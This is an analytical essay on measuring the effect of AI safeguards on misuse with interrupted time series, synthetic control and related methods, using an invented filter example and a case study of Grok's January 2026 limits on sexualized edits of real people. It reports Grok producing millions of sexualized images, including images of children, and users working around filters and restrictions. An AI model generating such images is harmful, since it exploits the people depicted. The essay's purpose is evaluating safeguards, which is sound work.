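# Estimating the effect of an AI safeguard on real-world misuse when every user gets it at once

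## The question, the data and the two methods

AI developers limit misuse partly through safeguards, which are changes to the product itself, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, or restricting a feature. In January 2026, for example, xAI limited how its chatbot Grok edits images of real people. Developers usually give a safeguard to all users on the same day. Such a simultaneous deployment is the obvious choice for protecting people, but it rules out the usual way of measuring an effect, a randomized trial. A trial estimates what a treatment did by comparing a group that got it with a group that didn't, and a simultaneous deployment leaves no untreated users for the comparison.

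Suppose that recorded abuse falls in the following weeks. The developer wants to know how much of the fall the safeguard caused. Part of it might have happened anyway, because a fad passed or a school term ended, and part might reflect moderators who looked less hard. What is missing is the counterfactual, the value that the measured outcome would have taken without the safeguard:

effect at time t = observed outcome at t − outcome at t without the safeguard

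Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that because we already observe the outcome with the intervention, estimating the intervention's effect is the same problem as estimating the counterfactual, which is the outcome without it. In *Time Series Treatment Effects Analysis with Always-Missing Controls*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2025) give an everyday example from the retailer Walmart, where nobody has ever observed late-December sales without Christmas.

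Epidemiologists and economists have long studied laws and health measures that reach a whole population at once. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series (ITS) arguably the "next best" approach when randomization isn't possible, if its assumptions hold. ITS projects a series' own past trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. The main alternative, synthetic control, uses units that never got the treatment to estimate what would have happened without it. For an AI product, those units would usually be other services.

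### Direct, total and net effect

"The effect of the safeguard" can mean any of three quantities, and they need not be close to one another.

- The direct effect is the change in model behaviour when users' requests stay fixed. A developer can measure it by running the same prompts through the old and the new version. There is no missing counterfactual, because the old version still exists.
- The total effect is the change in misuse on one service after its users have adapted. Attacker adaptation covers whatever misusers do in response: new wording, new accounts, a move to another tool.
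- The net effect is the change in misuse across all services. It differs from the total effect by displacement, meaning misuse that moves to another service, tool or technique instead of stopping.

A filter may block nearly all of a fixed set of test prompts but barely reduce misuse on the service, if people find new wording within a week. Misuse on the service may also fall sharply with almost no net effect on misuse overall, because the same people switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

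With data from a single service, an analyst can at best estimate the total effect. Adaptation on that service is part of the total effect, so it does not bias the estimate. But it makes the effect change over time, and an estimate for the first month after launch can't be applied to the sixth. To estimate the net effect, the analyst also needs data from the places where displaced misuse could go, which often have the worst records.

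### What abuse records measure

Four kinds of data are commonly used. Incident databases collect individual cases, mostly from press coverage and submissions. User reports are counts of complaints. Moderation actions are counts of the company's removals, blocked outputs and account bans. For sampled prevalence, reviewers label a random sample of posts or conversations, whether or not anyone complained about them.

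None of these is a count of abuse. They all obey the same identity:

recorded abuse = true abuse × share detected or reported

The share also includes duplicates and false alarms, so it can exceed one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the percentage change in the record is roughly the percentage change in abuse plus the percentage change in the share. If the share changes at launch, a method that uses only the record will count that change as part of the safeguard's effect. More data of the same kind will not help, because the record contains only the product of abuse and the share.

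Moderation counts are especially hard to interpret because the share of abuse they record depends largely on enforcement. If a company hires moderators or switches on a better classifier, removals go up even if abuse stays the same. Safeguards also change the share directly. A new filter may log every attempt it blocks, which adds to the count, or it may prevent an image from being created, which leaves users nothing to report. Sampled prevalence is less affected by enforcement, because the chance of drawing a given post does not depend on how hard moderators were looking that month. The estimate still depends on the reviewers' rules, and it needs a large sample when the abuse is rare.

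Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives tips about child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline, show how far a count of reports can diverge from actual misuse. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, according to Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society. For 2025, NCMEC's *The work never stops* gives more than 1.5 million, over twenty times as many. But 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. Stanford CIS, writing when only several hundred thousand of the Amazon reports were known, explains that they came from automatic scans of Amazon's training data for matches to images already on file. They were therefore not evidence of people making abuse images with AI. Without Amazon's reports, the rise is about sixfold. Even this figure needs care, because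 The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) notes that NCMEC had only recently started to track AI-related reports as a category. An analyst who took the full series as a measure of misuse would have seen a huge increase in 2025, and would mistake the end of Amazon's scanning for a large fall in misuse.

### Interrupted time series

The standard ITS model is a regression with a kink in it:

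Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

Y_t is the outcome in period t, say abuse reports per million requests in a given week. T0 is the launch date, and D_t is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient b0 is the level at the start of the series, b1 is the trend before launch in units per period, b2 is the jump at launch, and b3 is the change in slope from then on. The error term is e_t. The counterfactual after launch is the old line, b0 + b1·t, so the estimated effect in period t is b2 + b3·(t − T0). A negative b2 with a positive b3 could mean that the safeguard worked at once and then wore off as misusers adapted, or that it kept working while some unrelated cause pushed abuse up.

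The last term uses (t − T0) rather than t so that b2 is the jump at launch. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini originally printed this term as b3·t·D_t in their widely used tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016). In that version, b2 is the gap between the two lines at time zero, which may be years before launch, and the jump at launch is b2 + b3·T0. They corrected the equation in a 2020 corrigendum and warned that the old one could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates.

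Their worked example uses 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events to study Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute risk from smoke fades quickly, so they expected a sudden drop with no change of slope and left out b3. Admissions were 11 percent below the projected trend. Adjusting for the seasons hardly changed this estimate but widened its margin of error. The range was a drop of about 5 to 16 percent once they also allowed the counts to vary more than the simplest count model permits.

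Several practices from this example also apply to abuse data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues divide by population, and a developer whose user base is growing would need to divide by users or requests. They check for autocorrelation, which means that neighbouring months resemble each other more than the model accounts for and makes estimates look more certain than they are. They also insist on choosing the expected shape of the effect (a jump, a change in slope, or both) before looking at the outcome, because someone who tries several shapes on the same data will eventually find an effect in noise. They list a new blood test for heart damage, which hospitals had been adopting since 2000, as a possible confounder in the Italian data. The test changed detection, as a new abuse classifier would.

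Abadie considers the analysis of a single series effective for large, short-term effects. Over longer periods, other shocks to the outcome accumulate, and the projection cannot separate their effects from the safeguard's.

### Synthetic control and difference-in-differences

The natural way to account for those shocks is to compare against something untreated. Users of the same service cannot provide that comparison, but it might come from another service, a country where the safeguard has not launched, or a kind of abuse that the safeguard does not affect.

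Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group over the same period. The result equals the causal effect if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment. Comparative ITS subtracts the break in the comparison series' trend from the break in the treated series' trend.

Both leave open which comparison to use, and researchers have often settled this by an informal appeal to similarity. Synthetic control replaces the appeal with a calculation. Number the treated service 1 and the untreated units, the donor pool, 2 to J + 1. The counterfactual for service 1 is a weighted average of the donors:

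counterfactual at t = w_2·Y_2t + w_3·Y_3t + … + w_(J+1)·Y_(J+1)t

with every w_j ≥ 0 and all the weights adding up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average matches the treated service as closely as possible before the launch, both on past outcomes and on other characteristics that predict the outcome. Data from after the launch play no part in this choice. Then the weights stay fixed, the donors' later outcomes go into the formula, and the gap between the treated service and the weighted average is the estimated effect.

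Two of Abadie's examples are California's 1988 tobacco control programme, with other US states as donors, and German reunification, with a handful of rich countries standing in for a West Germany that never reunified. Usually only a few donors get any weight. Abadie regards this as one of the method's main attractions because readers can see which units make up the counterfactual and argue about each.

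Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the weighted average always lies within the range of the donors' values. This guards against wild extrapolation, but it also makes the method fail for extreme cases. If one image generator had far more abuse per user than any other service, no weighted average of the others would match it. The analyst can then use changes or growth rates instead of levels, though these are noisier. The outcomes also have to be on a comparable scale, so rates per user are safer than raw counts.

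### The identification assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the computed number to equal the causal effect. Six of them matter for safeguards.

- Nothing else changed at the same time. ITS needs this in full: any event near the launch that moves the outcome ends up in the estimate. Difference-in-differences, comparative ITS and synthetic control need less, since an event that hits the comparison units equally cancels out. They remain exposed to events peculiar to the treated service, such as a new model released in the same update.
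- The trend was stable. For ITS the old trend must be the one that would have continued. For difference-in-differences the two groups must share their trend, and for synthetic control the treated unit and its donors must go on responding to common causes as they did before. A longer history usually helps, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues and Abadie both warn against reaching back past a point where the series behaved differently.
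- No one reacted early. All the methods need this. If a company announces a restriction and people rush to use the feature while they can, the period before launch looks worse than normal and the later fall looks bigger. The usual repair for such anticipation is to move the start date in the analysis back to before the announcement.
- Measurement stayed the same. Again all the methods need it. A comparison series helps only if its detected share changed in the same proportion, which is hard to believe when two companies run separate moderation teams.
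- The safeguard left the donors untouched. ITS has no donors and escapes this one. Every method with a comparison group needs it, and displacement breaks it: misuse that moves to a donor service raises the counterfactual and makes the safeguard look better than it was. If rivals copied the safeguard, the error would run the other way.
- The counterfactual fitted well beforehand. Synthetic control depends on this most. A close match over many periods limits the bias, while a close match over a few can be luck. ITS needs a past regular enough to forecast from. Difference-in-differences tolerates a gap in levels as long as the two lines ran parallel.

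The conditions on donors conflict. Abadie recommends donors that are exposed to the same shocks as the treated unit, but these tend to be its close neighbours, which are also the most likely to be affected by the treatment. The conflict is sharp for AI services because the best match for an image generator is another image generator with similar users, and that is where a frustrated user would go next. An analyst can drop the suspect donors and accept a worse fit, or keep them and state the direction of the bias.

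Placebo tests check some of these conditions. The analyst repeats the calculation for a date or a unit with no treatment and measures the "effect" that appears. Abadie shows the German analysis with reunification moved back to 1980. The synthetic West Germany still follows the real one through the 1980s, and the gap still opens around 1990. Such a result is good evidence that the match was not a coincidence, but it cannot rule out a second event at the true date, because the earlier data would not show it. No test can reliably detect an effect that is small relative to the ordinary fluctuations in the series, which are often large for abuse counts.

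### When every unit is affected

Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, sort the methods by where the counterfactual comes from. A control-based method takes it from the outcomes of untreated units (donors) after the launch. Difference-in-differences is the standard example, and synthetic control is another. A forecast-based method, such as interrupted time series (ITS), takes it from the treated units' own outcomes before the launch, so it can be used when all the donors are contaminated or there are none.

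Control-based methods need units that the treatment did not reach, even indirectly, and the analyst has to know which units these are. If the treatment reached every unit in the data, the analyst can estimate the no-treatment outcome only by forecasting it from data from before the treatment. Displacement does not bias this forecast, because it had not started when those data were collected. But the analyst must assume that no one anticipated the change, that the process behind the outcome would have stayed stable without it, and that the earlier data are informative enough to predict the outcome.

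If the data cover only one service, a simultaneous deployment leaves no unaffected users to serve as controls. Control-based methods could still be used with data on units outside that service that the safeguard does not affect. Celli and colleagues make a similar point about a city whose transport policy affects every neighbourhood but not other cities. Other AI services could likewise serve as controls, as long as misusers do not move between services.

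Their simulations gave an invented policy to 200 of 3,109 US counties and let it spill over to neighbours. When it was known which counties neither the policy nor its spillovers had reached, the control-based estimate of the average effect on all counties was almost exactly right and varied little from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.017, with a true effect of 0.772). When the spillovers were mapped poorly, it missed more than half of the effect. When they reached every county, it could not be computed. The forecasts were close to the true effect on average in all these settings, but their standard deviation was about 0.55 or more, so a single forecast could easily be off by most of the effect. The standard deviation was hardly smaller when averaging over all 3,109 counties than over the 200 treated ones, probably because the simulation includes random shocks common to all counties,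 which do not average out.

A real case shows why the choice matters for displacement. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police at Jewish and Muslim institutions. The economists Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared protected blocks with others and found that car theft fell by about 75 percent where the police stood, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. They acknowledged that thieves might have gone elsewhere unseen. Celli and colleagues reanalysed the 876 blocks with forecasts. In August thefts per block and month were 0.049 below forecast on the 37 protected blocks, though that figure alone is within the range of chance, and 0.041 above forecast on the 452 blocks more than two blocks away. Over all blocks the average was a rise of 0.029. The total effect on the protected blocks was a reduction, and the net effect across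 the neighbourhoods was an increase. (Their own "direct effect" means something else again: the effect of a unit's own treatment with its neighbours' treatment held constant.)

I would not lean heavily on that increase.

The forecasts rest on less than four months of earlier data, and a general rise in car theft in August and September would have produced the same positive numbers on distant blocks even without displacement. A difference-in-differences analysis of the same data, which would cancel out a general rise, estimates an average effect over all blocks that is slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. But that analysis assumes the policy didn't affect the distant blocks, which is the point in dispute. A placebo test on the last month before the policy found little effect, which supports the forecasts but isn't conclusive.

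### Unbiased forecasts and accurate forecasts

If a forecast has to stand in for the control group, the most accurate forecasting model looks like the natural choice. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, argue that it is the wrong target. Their estimator forecasts each individual's outcome from that individual's own past, subtracts the forecast from what happened, and averages the differences:

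estimated effect = average over individuals of (observed outcome − forecast outcome)

Forecasters usually judge a model by its squared error, which is the variance of the forecast plus the square of its bias. A model with some bias can score well if its variance is much lower, and this trade-off is worthwhile for predicting one person's behaviour. In an average over thousands of people, however, independent errors largely cancel, while a bias that all the forecasts share carries over in full to the estimated effect.

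Unbiased forecasts are fairly easy to get. If the outcome without treatment fluctuates around a constant mean, drifts as a random walk, or does both, then any weighted average of past values is unbiased, including the plain mean, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and sum to one. If there is also a deterministic trend, the analyst can fit a polynomial in time. Its order must be at least that of the true trend, because a straight line fitted to a curved trend gives biased forecasts. An order that is too high only makes the forecasts less precise. Since analysts cannot reliably determine the true order from the data, Botosaru and colleagues suggest reporting results for several orders, from a constant up to a cubic. When everyone has the same launch date and the same polynomial, the procedure gives the same answer as fitting one trend to the average series, as ITS does.

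*Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) offers some practical support by testing counterfactual predictions against six past experiments that had real control groups. The predictions, built from a large set of donor units, detected the true effects and got their direction right. But machine-learning methods could bias the estimated size of the effects, particularly when old training data was used to evaluate a long-running treatment. The remedy was to account for bias explicitly when tuning the models.

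Botosaru and colleagues state that their baseline method assumes no unforeseeable shock hit everyone between the launch and the measurement. This limits how well the argument applies to a safeguard, because a viral trend in the week of the launch would be such a shock, and more user histories would not protect against it. Removing its effect requires either a group that experienced the shock but did not get the safeguard, or a second outcome on the same service that was affected only by the shock. For a filter on sexual images, the second outcome might be reports of another kind of abuse that rises and falls with the same traffic but that the filter does not affect.

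## How the estimates go wrong: an invented safeguard with numbers

An estimate can be badly wrong even when the series before launch looks perfectly regular. We invented the following case because in a real one we couldn't know the true effect or break one assumption at a time.

A developer counts confirmed abuse cases on its service every week. For 20 weeks the count follows 800 + 10t exactly, where t is the week number, so it climbs from 810 to 1,000. In week 21 the developer gives every user a new filter, and over weeks 21 to 30 the count averages 700. ITS extends the old line through those ten weeks, whose average week number is 25.5, and forecasts an average of 800 + 10 × 25.5 = 1,055 cases a week. The estimated effect is therefore 700 − 1,055 = −355 cases a week, a fall of 34 percent.

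The fit before launch could not be better. Yet the same 30 counts are compatible with very different true effects.

### A change in detection

Suppose that before launch the developer caught 50 percent of abuse. The forecast of 1,055 recorded cases then corresponds to 2,110 true ones. If the filter came with a better classifier that raised the share caught to 60 percent, the 700 recorded cases correspond to 700 / 0.6 = 1,167 true cases, a fall of 45 percent. If misusers instead switched to wording that moderators failed to recognize, and the share caught dropped to 40 percent, there were 1,750 true cases, a fall of only 17 percent, and if it dropped to 33 percent, true abuse did not fall.

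The correction depends only on the ratio of the two shares:

true abuse after launch / true abuse without the safeguard = (700 / 1,055) ÷ (new share / old share)

A developer can therefore correct the estimate without knowing whether it catches half of all abuse or a twentieth, provided it knows that the share it catches rose by a fifth. A fall in the share is more dangerous than a rise, because it makes the safeguard look better than it is. A fall is also likely, because the clumsiest misusers probably give up first and those who remain are better at avoiding notice.

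Cochrane EPOC's *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* (2017), a checklist for reviewers of health-care studies, rates an interrupted time series (ITS) study as having a high risk of bias if the intervention was likely to affect data collection. An ITS study of any filter that logs what it blocks would get that rating.

### A second event in the same week

If detection is again constant but the developer also banned a large batch of accounts in week 21, the counterfactual for the filter includes the bans but not the filter. The bans alone would have removed 100 cases a week, so the counterfactual is 955 rather than 1,055, and the filter's effect is 700 − 955 = −255 cases a week.

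The weekly counts can't separate the two effects, because both measures reduce the count in the same week, so the figure of 100 has to come from another source. The developer could look up how many cases the banned accounts used to generate, though this overstates the ban's effect if their owners came back under new names. Daily counts would help if the bans came on Monday and the filter on Thursday. Cochrane EPOC asks for "compelling arguments" that the intervention was independent of other changes, which for a software company means a full log of the product changes and enforcement actions around the launch. Companies often bundle such changes into one release, and then the data can only support an estimate of their combined effect.

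### Displacement to the donors

Now suppose there is no ban wave, and the developer builds a synthetic control from three rival services. Assume for simplicity that each rival would also have averaged 1,055 cases in weeks 21 to 30 without the filter. But some frustrated users move to the rivals, which adds 60 cases a week to each.

| Cases per week | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
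|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 1,055 | 700 | −355 |
| Three rivals together | 3,165 | 3,345 | +180 |
| All four services | 4,220 | 4,045 | −175 |

The weights in a synthetic control sum to one, so any weighted average of the three rivals is now 1,115. The estimate is 700 − 1,115 = −415, but the total effect is −355 and the net effect is −175. Of the estimated reduction of 415, 175 are cases that stopped, 180 are cases that moved to a rival, and 60 are an artefact of the raised counterfactual.

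The error makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, because each displaced case both lowers the developer's count and raises the counterfactual. Difference-in-differences has the same defect. As Celli and colleagues note, when spillovers are unknown, it gives the total effect on the treated units minus the spillover onto the controls, which here is −355 − 60.

Even the net effect of −175 is reliable only if all four services catch the same share of abuse. If the developer catches half and the rivals a quarter, true abuse fell by 710 cases on the developer's service and rose by 720 on the others, so the filter did not reduce total abuse.

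Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, give the general formula for the bias:

bias = −(w_2·s_2 + w_3·s_3 + … )

where w_j is the weight of donor j and s_j is the spillover onto it. It matters, then, where the misuse goes. If all 180 displaced cases went to a single rival with a weight of 0.7, the bias would be −126 and the estimate −481. Cao and Dowd warn that the method may even select for such donors, when spillovers run along the same channels that make two units move together.

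Cao and Dowd's real example is California's 1989 tobacco tax. Smokers could shop in neighbouring Nevada, which has a large weight in the standard synthetic California. Cao and Dowd estimate that cross-border and similar effects raised Nevada's sales by up to 27 packs per person a year. Once they allow for this, they find no statistically detectable effect of the tax in its first two years, whereas there is one under the standard method. For later years the two methods give roughly the same results.

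In the invented case we know that the 60 extra cases per rival are displaced misuse, but a real analyst would see only that cases at the rivals had risen above their trend. If the rise came from a viral fad that reached every service, the developer's service would have had 60 extra cases too. Then the right counterfactual is 1,115, the right estimate is −415, and the ITS estimate of −355 understates the reduction. To choose between the two estimates, the analyst has to know why cases at the rivals rose.

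O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, offer a partial test for spillovers. They forecast each donor's first value after launch from the donors' earlier data and drop any donor whose actual value falls outside the forecast range. A failed forecast can mean a spillover or a shift in the causes that all units share, and they acknowledge that nobody can be sure which without outside knowledge. For AI services, that knowledge might be forum posts where users recommend a rival, or a burst of new accounts at the rival just after the launch.

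Dropping suspect donors works poorly when the remaining donors are very different from the treated unit. Cao and Dowd simulated a treated unit with a true effect of 5, 13 contaminated donors and 37 clean ones. When the clean donors closely resembled the treated unit, a synthetic control built from them alone had a typical error of 1.1. When they were very different, the error was 3.8, and the chance of detecting the effect with a placebo test fell from 99 to 20 percent. In the invented case, dropping the suspect donors would leave none.

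The alternative is to keep a suspect donor and estimate its spillover as a second unknown, as Di Stefano and Mellace (2024) do in *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method*. Say that only one rival gains 60 cases, that it has a weight of 0.5, and that the other half of the weight is on unaffected services. The gap between the developer's service and its synthetic control is −385. The analyst also builds a synthetic control for the rival, in which the developer's service happens to have a weight of 0.2, and finds a gap of +131. That makes two equations:

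developer's effect − 0.5 × rival's effect = −385

rival's effect − 0.2 × developer's effect = 131

Solving the equations gives −355 for the developer and +60 for the rival, both of which are correct. The method requires the analyst to know which services the safeguard might have affected, and some donors must be unaffected. If every donor gains cases, the equations have no unique solution unless the analyst also assumes something about the pattern of spillover, such as how it fades with distance.

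### Too few donors for a small p-value

Real counts are noisy, so an analyst must also check whether chance could produce a gap of this size. The standard check for synthetic control is a placebo test across units. The analyst treats each donor in turn as if it were the treated unit, builds a synthetic control for it, and divides its typical gap after launch by its typical gap before launch. In Abadie's formula, the p-value is the share of all J + 1 units (the J donors plus the treated unit) whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's.

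Because the p-value calculation always includes the treated unit, the p-value can't be below 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of donors. With three rivals as donors, the minimum is 0.25, even if the filter ended all abuse overnight. The developer would need 19 donors to reach the conventional 0.05, and it is doubtful that 19 comparable AI services keep comparable abuse records.

Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that two of the best-known applications, on terrorism in the Basque Country and on German reunification, had too few units to reach a p-value of 0.05. The California study had 39 states, and its p-value of 0.026 is 1/39. Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time, which gives many more reference estimates and a finer scale of p-values. In simulations with 30 states, their test kept the false alarm rate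 below a 2 percent target, which the ordinary test could not have used. With only four services, however, their test run at the 5 percent level guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most one in four.

Another way to enlarge the pool is to add placebo dates to the placebo units, as *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) does when donors are scarce. Three rivals and 16 dates would nominally lower the floor to 0.05. But the 16 dates would mostly reuse the same weeks, because 20 weeks of history contain only two separate ten-week windows, and fitting the model requires one of them.

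All these p-values also assume that every unit was equally likely to be the treated one. Abadie treats this as a benchmark and concedes that it can be hard to picture. His example is German reunification, where it is unclear which country France would have reunified with if it had been treated instead of West Germany. Developers tend to act when abuse is rising or after a scandal, so they don't pick launch dates or services at random either. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result could lose its significance at the 5 percent level if states' chances of being treated differed from equal chances by a factor of more than about 1.4.

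### Rare harms

Some of the harms that matter most, such as serious help with a weapon, produce a handful of known incidents a year. Suppose the developer expects four incidents in a year without the safeguard, and that incidents are independent, so the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the safeguard has no effect, the chance of a year with no incidents is e^−4, or 1.8 percent, and the chance of a year with one or none is 9.2 percent. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would therefore show a significant reduction only if the year had no incidents.

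If a safeguard halves the rate, the expected number of incidents falls to two, and the chance of seeing none is e^−2, about 14 percent. The test would therefore miss this large effect about six times in seven. When the test did detect the effect, the estimate would be too high, because zero incidents look like a 100 percent reduction when the true reduction is 50 percent.

This calculation is also generous because it treats the expected number as known. If that number is just the count of four incidents from one earlier year, even zero incidents the next year isn't significant. With an unchanged rate, the chance that all four incidents would fall in the earlier year is (1/2)^4, or 6.25 percent.

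More data would solve the statistical problem. If 20 incidents were expected without the safeguard, a count of 12 or fewer would be statistically significant, and a safeguard that halves the rate would produce such a count about 79 percent of the time. But at four incidents a year that takes five years, and no one could believe that models, users and detection had otherwise stayed the same for that long. Abadie suggests using leading indicators when effects are slow to appear. A developer could similarly count attempts or near misses, which are more common than completed harms. However, the safeguard may change how the developer records them, which would bring back the detection problem.

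### What the usual checks can detect

Placebo dates are the easiest check. The analyst pretends that the filter launched in week 11, fits the line to weeks 1 to 10 and forecasts weeks 11 to 20. The check can expose a trend that was already changing or a model that forecasts badly, but it cannot distinguish the versions of the invented case. They differ only from week 21 on, so the placebo effect is exactly zero in all of them. Botosaru and colleagues therefore treat a placebo estimate near zero as a lack of evidence against the assumptions, not as proof of them. The check also misses any seasonal pattern that the history is too short to contain. If week 1 fell in early January, weeks 21 to 30 would run from late May into July, and a summer drop among students would look like an effect of the filter.

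Moving the start date back helps when users react before the launch. Suppose that the developer had announced the filter in advance and a rush of users had added 150 cases in each of weeks 19 and 20. A line fitted to all 20 weeks would then be too steep. It would forecast 1,131 cases instead of 1,055, which would change the estimated effect from −355 to −431. If the analyst moves the start back to week 19 and fits the line to weeks 1 to 18, the forecast returns to 1,055. A large change like this suggests that people reacted early. The check fails if the rush began before the new start date, as it might if leaks or rumours preceded the announcement, and it does not address anything that happened at the launch itself. Abadie notes that moving the date too far back does not in itself bias a synthetic control estimate, because the method lets the effect vary over time. It does leave fewer weeks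 to fit.

Leaving out donors one at a time shows whether the result depends on a single unit. If one rival had gained all 180 displaced cases and the three had equal weights, the full estimate would be −415. Without that rival it would be −355, and without either of the others it would be −445. A spread this wide should prompt the analyst to find out what happened at that rival, though the cause could be displacement or an event specific to the rival. But when each rival gains 60 cases, the estimate stays at −415 whichever one the analyst removes, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

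A placebo outcome, a second outcome that the safeguard does not affect, can reveal a coincidence. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires that it also share the sources of bias the analyst is worried about. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) describes two examples. Researchers who linked acute stress to deaths from heart disease found no matching rise in cancer deaths, which supported their claim. Others linked *E. coli* to diarrhoea but found a similar rise in respiratory symptoms, which suggested that at least part of the link was due to confounding.

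For the invented filter, the placebo outcome might be spam reports on the same service. If spam also fell by about a tenth in week 21, the ban wave would be a likely cause. Subtracting the fall in spam from the fall in abuse would correct the estimate only if the bans cut both by the same proportion. A flat spam count would not show that the estimate is unbiased. The banned accounts may never have sent spam, or two biases may have cancelled out, which *Negative controls* warns can happen with such null results in general. For example, a new report button might have raised spam reports while the bans lowered them. Spam reports would also be a poor placebo outcome if people blocked by the filter turned to spamming, because the filter would then affect those reports.

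A measurement change that affects every kind of report, such as new review staff, would also show up in the spam count. But neither the spam count nor the other three checks would reveal a new classifier that detects only the targeted abuse. To find that kind of change, the developer has to measure what share of the abuse the system caught before and after the launch. For example, the same reviewers could label random samples of conversations from both periods, and the developer could compare their labels with what the system caught at the time.

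## Grok's limits on editing images of real people, January 2026

The invented developer had 20 regular weeks of counts and a single launch date. xAI had neither when it restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026. The abuse had risen sharply only days before, and several measures followed within about a week. Outsiders could still measure a lot, because Grok posted its images publicly on the social network X, which belongs to the same group of companies as xAI.

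Users can reach Grok in three ways, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The @Grok account replies to people in public threads, and its images are public by default. "Grok on X" is a chat function in X, and "Standalone Grok" is xAI's own app and website. Images made in the last two stay private unless the user shares them. The outside counts below cover only the @Grok account.

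### The timeline

- 23–24 December 2025: xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to the standalone site, and they could post the result on X.
- 28 December: xAI and X began to investigate sexualized edits, by their own account to the Canadian regulator. On the same day @Grok posted an apology for an image of two young girls.
- 31 December: Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Interest then exploded, report the New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.
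- 2–5 January 2026: French authorities opened an investigation, Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, and the European NGO AI Forensics published a first analysis.
- 8–9 January: X limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, has Grok announcing it on 9 January. TechSpot (2026) reports that the limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to @Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, by a long press in its app, and in the standalone app.
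- 12 January: The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- 14 January, in the evening (15 January in Europe): X announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, paying or not. X also said it would geoblock the generation of such images, on @Grok and Grok on X, in places where they are illegal.

### What outsiders measured

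The largest number comes from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. In its data, which Conger and colleagues used, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Several groups estimated what share was sexualized. AI Forensics did so first, in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), and took a second sample for its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day for Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

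| Measured by | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours, about 5–6 Jan | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
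| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Not stated | Anyone in minimal attire | under 10% |

All rows but the last describe the surge, and their figures differ partly because their definitions differ. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and arrived at 1.8 million, which they meant to be a conservative figure. CCDH also counted images of men and children. It found that 65 percent of 20,000 randomly drawn images met its definition, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million total. The sampling error on that percentage is less than one percentage point, so any serious error would have to come from the labelling. CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

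The totals don't match well either. Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. If these were 85 percent of the output, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, but Tweet Binder's total works out to 20,000 an hour. Oh may have chosen a quiet day, or one of the collections may have missed or double-counted posts. So it would be unsafe to subtract a count in one collection from a count in another.

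Only AI Forensics measured both before and after the limits. For the first window, Bouchaud collected images without filtering for content and had a Google model label each one. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. The sample came from 8,500 users and was not exhaustive. The later brief reports the fall to under 10 percent without giving the size of the second sample, though a few hundred images would suffice to distinguish 10 percent from 53 percent.

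### Which measure lowered the share?

AI Forensics infers from the fall that X had put "some safeguards" in place. X announced the obvious candidate, the restriction of 14 January, on the evening of the second of the two days sampled, after most of the second window had passed. A change that took effect at the announcement therefore cannot explain most of the fall. But X described the measures as already implemented, and engineers may have switched them on a day or more earlier. In that case the launch date, T0 in the ITS equation, is unknown.

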